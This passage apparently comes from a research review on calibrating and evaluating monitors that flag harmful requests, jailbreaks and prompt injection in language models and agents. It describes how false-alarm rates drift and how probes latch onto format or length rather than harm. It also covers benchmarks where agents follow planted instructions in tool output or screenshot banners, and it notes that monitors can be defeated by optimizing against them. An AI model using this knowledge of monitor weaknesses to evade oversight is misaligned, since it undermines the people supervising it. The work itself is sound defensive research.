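The ranking argument fails if new normal cases come from a different source than the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues give an upper limit of α + ε for the false positive rate in that case. Here ε is the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them.

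This limit is little help when α is tiny. Suppose 1% of a service's normal requests start to arrive in a new language, and these requests always score above the threshold. An alarm calibrated to flag 0.01% of normal requests would then flag about 1.01% of them, roughly a hundred times as many as planned.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect by setting thresholds to flag 5% of the curated prompts in Dolly and then applying them to messages real users had sent to a chatbot. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless messages, depending on the chat model. A windowed perplexity filter flagged 12.2% to 17.4%.

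Recalibrating on real messages brought the rate back to about 5%, but it also cut MTK's average recall on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%, so much of the detection had depended on the loose threshold. A small error in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks of a single kind are caught. MTK caught 11.4% of one family of suffix attacks when it flagged 5.4% of normal messages, and 100% of that family when it flagged 7.6%.

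A very cautious threshold doesn't prevent false alarms when the inputs change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which studies alarms based on text similarity, set thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the alarms flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the cautious threshold had also reduced the real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one.

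Some changes do less harm. Bista and colleagues calibrated their alarm on one collection of legitimate email and tested it on another, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The actual rate was 2.1% with one scorer and 1.7% with another, but it stayed below the target in three other combinations.

An operator can often notice a shift in the data without labels. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a conformal classifier that lists every label it can't rule out. On data from a new source, the list was empty for 96 to 100% of inputs, which should be rare when the calibration is sound. For an ordinary alarm, the operator can watch the overall alarm rate instead. Harmful requests are normally so rare that nearly all alarms are false. If an alarm calibrated to flag 1% of traffic starts flagging 3%, either normal use has changed or someone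 is attacking on a large scale. Reading a random sample of the flagged cases should show which. If normal use has changed, the alarm needs new calibration data.

### Requirements for a valid alarm

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) argues that a good probe is not yet a valid alarm and lists eight things to settle before testing an alarm.

| Requirement | What the builder specifies |
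|---|---|
| Target | The event to predict, such as a harmful request or a harmful action |
| Observability | The text and system information available without activations at the same moment |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same, so that variants of one task don't appear in both training and test data |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score, relative to the action |
| Unit | Whether false alarms count per message, per task or per session |
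| Comparator | A rival monitor that uses only the visible information |
| Calibration | The independent normal cases and the rule that set the threshold |
| Cost | Computing, human review and the harm done by wrong interventions |

Builders can easily confuse the false-alarm rate per check with the rate per task when they monitor agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty checks it is 64%. But if the same 5% of tasks trigger every check, the rate per task stays at 5%, so the rate per check doesn't determine the rate per task. Builders can avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the highest score in each normal task.

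Gao also uses a stricter rule than ordinary conformal calibration, requiring 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the budget. For a 5% budget, this takes at least 59 independent normal tasks, with the threshold set at their highest score. More than 5% of normal tasks would exceed that threshold only if all 59 fell outside the highest-scoring 5%, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. A 10% budget takes 29 tasks, and the 0.01% budget in the million-request example would take about 30,000.

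### What activations added

The model computes an activation from everything it has read, so the activation can't contain information about the outcome that is missing from that input. Gao points out that a probe can still beat a text classifier by making the information easier to extract, and tested whether this happens on four benchmarks.

Two of them concern single requests. One uses the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' study, and the other involves predicting, before a small Llama model has written anything, whether it will refuse a request. The other two concern agents. In AgentDojo, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B reads tool output containing planted instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent will fail at tasks in customer-management software.

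The table shows recall at thresholds set for false positive rates of 5% and 10%.

| Benchmark | Target rate | Visible information | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 5% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| High-stakes requests | 10% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 10% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
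| AgentDojo | 10% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Activations helped most on single requests at the stricter setting. The gain on high-stakes requests may partly reflect a weak baseline, because the visible-information monitor there used only word features. The refusal result is stronger evidence, because the visible-information monitor in that test also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model and still caught fewer refusals than the combined monitor, with more false alarms.

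On AgentDojo, activations added nothing useful. A version that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. The thresholds meant to flag 10% of safe cases flagged 18.7 to 20%. Gao calculates that an overshoot as large as the activation monitor's would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The calibration and test tasks must therefore have differed, even though the agent and the code were the same.

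ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent normal tasks for calibration, too few for either threshold, so the alarm never fired. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

Choosing a probe by AUROC can also select the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for performance at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting failed, and recall fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.

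These results come from small models, and the agent results also come from few tasks, so they are more useful for identifying how an alarm can fail than for estimating how often alarms on agents fail.

### Changes in the numerical set-up

Scores can change even when the requests stay the same. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order often depends on how many requests a graphics processor handles at once (the batch size). Khatri measured the effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), using probes on three models with four to eight billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Khatri varied the batch size from 4 to 16 and tested float32 and two shorter, less precise number formats, float16 and bfloat16.

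| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | – | – | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

The changes barely affected probes that read the prompt. Later in the text, rounding sometimes changed which word the model chose, and from then on the probe was reading a different text. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size caused a quarter of the texts to diverge by the 20th token. With float32, the same change altered no tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

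Most of this does not show up in accuracy because the changes cancel out. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other. An operator should therefore count how many verdicts change between two runs, and calibrate the alarm on the set-up that will be deployed. One combination, Gemma 3 4B in float16, failed outright because its activations were too large for the format, and most of the stored values were not numbers. A monitor has to detect such values and withhold the score.

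Khatri tested easy tasks with well-separated classes and expects safety probes with stricter thresholds to be more sensitive. Distance-based alarms may also be more sensitive, since changing the batch size in bfloat16 replaced about 3% of an activation's ten nearest neighbours, even at the prompt.

The effect of rounding on residuals is untested. Rounding moved bfloat16 activations by about 1% of their length. If a residual is a tenth as long as its activation, that error could be 10% of the residual's length. But the rounding error was largest in the directions where activations vary most, and a PCA model captures those directions, so most of the error may not end up in the residual.

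### Removing the effect of length, rarity and format

A well-calibrated alarm can still respond to the wrong thing. To check for this, a builder can fit a regression on normal cases that predicts the score from nuisance variables (length, average token rarity, language, format and topic). The builder then subtracts the predicted score from the actual score for every case, normal or harmful, sets a new threshold, and measures recall again to see how much detection remains.

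Suppose the score of a normal prompt averages 2 plus 0.01 for each token. A harmful prompt of 500 tokens scores 7.2, which is 0.2 above the average of 7 for its length. A harmless prompt of 50 tokens scores 3.5, which is 1.0 above the average of 2.5 for its length. The original score ranked the harmful prompt as more suspicious only because it was longer.

Machine-made suffixes contain rare tokens, so correcting the alarm for rarity removes real evidence of an attack as well as rarity that has nothing to do with one. A drop in recall after the correction therefore doesn't prove the alarm worthless. The builder has to judge whether the next attack will also contain rare tokens.

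Sometimes the nuisance can be removed directly. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied an alarm that detects employees who misuse their access. The score is a language model's average surprisal over a simulated log of a worker's day. Part of the log describes the worker (job, calendar, personality measures) and part describes what the worker did. The table shows how well three versions of the score separated a worker's days of misuse from the same worker's normal days.

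| Tokens that count towards the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.684 |
| Description of the worker | 0.523 |
| Behaviour | 0.851 |

The full score partly reflected who the worker was. This would be hard to detect with the usual evaluation, because 99.5% of its comparisons between a misuse day and a normal day involve two different people. Dropping the descriptive tokens from the score does not completely remove their influence, since the model still takes them as input before it predicts the behaviour.

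Regression can't help if every harmful case has one format and every normal case another, because the data can't show whether the alarm responds to harm or to format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) addresses this problem in probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, so a probe can reach almost 100% accuracy from format alone. The remedy was to write test questions in a casual style and casual requests in a test style, match the lengths, and train on all four combinations. Changing the names in EleutherAI's Alice and Bob prompts served a similar purpose.

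The reference data can also introduce a format effect. MTK compares each prompt with stored harmless and harmful examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues found three badly formatted prompts among the harmful ones. Over 50 random selections of examples, MTK ranked one family of suffix attacks on Llama 2 better when it had stored more of these prompts.

### Matched comparisons

A more direct test compares harmful cases with harmless ones that are just as unusual. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, applied this test to an agent that operates websites from screenshots. They trained a probe to detect banners carrying malicious instructions, and it separated screenshots with these banners from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banners' text but kept the position, font and colour.

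| Malicious banner compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clean screenshot | 0.998 |
| Blank coloured rectangle | 0.990 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Scrambled text | 0.489 |

The probe evidently responded to a banner with writing on it and did not distinguish an attack from gibberish. Each of the last three rows uses only 20 pairs of screenshots, so the test could have missed a modest ability to distinguish scrambled text. The 0.718 is also consistent with some sensitivity to meaning. When the attack was hidden in a page's text instead, similar probes tended to rank malicious insertions as less suspicious than harmless ones of about the same length.

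The unusual harmless cases should resemble the attacks in whatever way might mislead the alarm. If a probe reacts to vocabulary, these cases should be harmless text with dangerous-sounding words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flagged players asking for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading diseases, because of names such as "Neo-Ebola".

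Some detectors pass this kind of test. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an autoencoder-based detector on exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics, subjects far from its training data. On all three models tested, the exam questions scored about the same as ordinary questions and well below attacks. But exam questions have a conventional form even when their subject is unfamiliar, so this result doesn't rule out false alarms on harmless prompts that look strange.

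The opposite comparison is between harmful cases that look familiar and normal ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals and wrote each one both plainly and inside a jailbreak. Because the harmless goals were also put in jailbreaks, a score could not succeed just by detecting the jailbreak. Their classifier, which computed a score from a Llama model's attention, separated harmful from harmless goals with an AUROC of 0.936 when the goals were plain and 0.803 when they were inside jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of harmful goals that produced harmful answers from 5% to 27%.

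Among the wrapped harmful prompts, the 27 that worked tended to score lower than the 73 that failed, with an AUROC of 0.220. At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the failures and only four of the successes. Its 35% recall therefore overstated its value, since most of the harmful prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A builder should measure recall on attacks that work against the model being protected. Earlier work cited by Tehabsim and colleagues shows that an attacker can also defeat an activation monitor by optimizing against it.

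### Trying a cheap baseline

If a word count does as well as an elaborate monitor on a test, the test is no evidence that the monitor detects anything deeper. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same data as their probes. Its accuracy was above 95% on most pairs of datasets, close to the probes' near-perfect scores. The probes may do more than count words, but these datasets can't show whether they do.

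The baseline also needs checking. In Li, Fan and Zhuang's tests on hidden text, a baseline using four simple numbers had an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. But one of the four numbers was the difference in length between the page and its clean version, which is always zero for a clean page. A monitor in service has no clean version to compare with, so the result is more a sign of a flawed test than of a good baseline.

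Luo, Deng and colleagues' score fared better because prompt length explained little of what it detected. A classifier given only the length of each prompt had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62.

Useful baselines for text include length, perplexity and word counts. Compressed file size is a good baseline for images because it closely tracks likelihood. A baseline may also be worth running alongside the main monitor. At the 1% setting, windowed perplexity caught every attack in one suffix family on three of Tehabsim and colleagues' four chat models, while the internal detectors caught almost none of them.

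### Responding to an alarm

An operator can inspect a flagged case, defer the decision or block the request. The right choice depends on how many alarms are true and how serious a mistake would be.

Inspection does the least harm to users but takes the most labour. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the roughly 10,000 alarms in the million-request example take about 840 hours, and the 190 at the lower false positive rate take 16. Reviewers who find only one real case in every 112 alarms are also likely to stop looking carefully. Reading private messages also intrudes on the privacy of people whose harmless requests set off the alarm.

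Deferring means getting more evidence before acting, for example by asking the user to confirm an ambiguous request, holding an agent's action until someone approves it, or passing the case to a larger monitor. Suppose a second monitor clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 500 false alarms and 81 true ones, which is a great improvement even though nine true cases are missed. The second monitor adds computation and delay, and it helps less if both monitors make the same mistakes.

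Blocking stops harm immediately, but every false alarm becomes a refusal. At a 1% false positive rate, the alarm blocks 111 normal requests for each harmful one it stops, so blocking is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful request outweighs 111 wrong refusals. At a 0.01% rate, the alarm blocks about one normal request for each harmful one.

Bista and colleagues use the p-value to choose among these responses. Their system clears an email if its p-value is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst between 0.01 and 0.10, sends it to a specialist between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it reversibly at 0.005 or below. Applied to the million requests, the same thresholds could send 90,000 normal requests to analysts and block 5,000. They suit email, where one message in fifty or a hundred may be malicious, but not a service where one request in ten thousand is harmful.

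Acting on an accurate alarm can still make outcomes worse. Gao cites a study in which a critic predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, yet letting it intervene could lower the agents' success rate. Gao did not measure the downsides of review or blocking, so an operator would have to estimate them in a trial that compares outcomes with and without these interventions.
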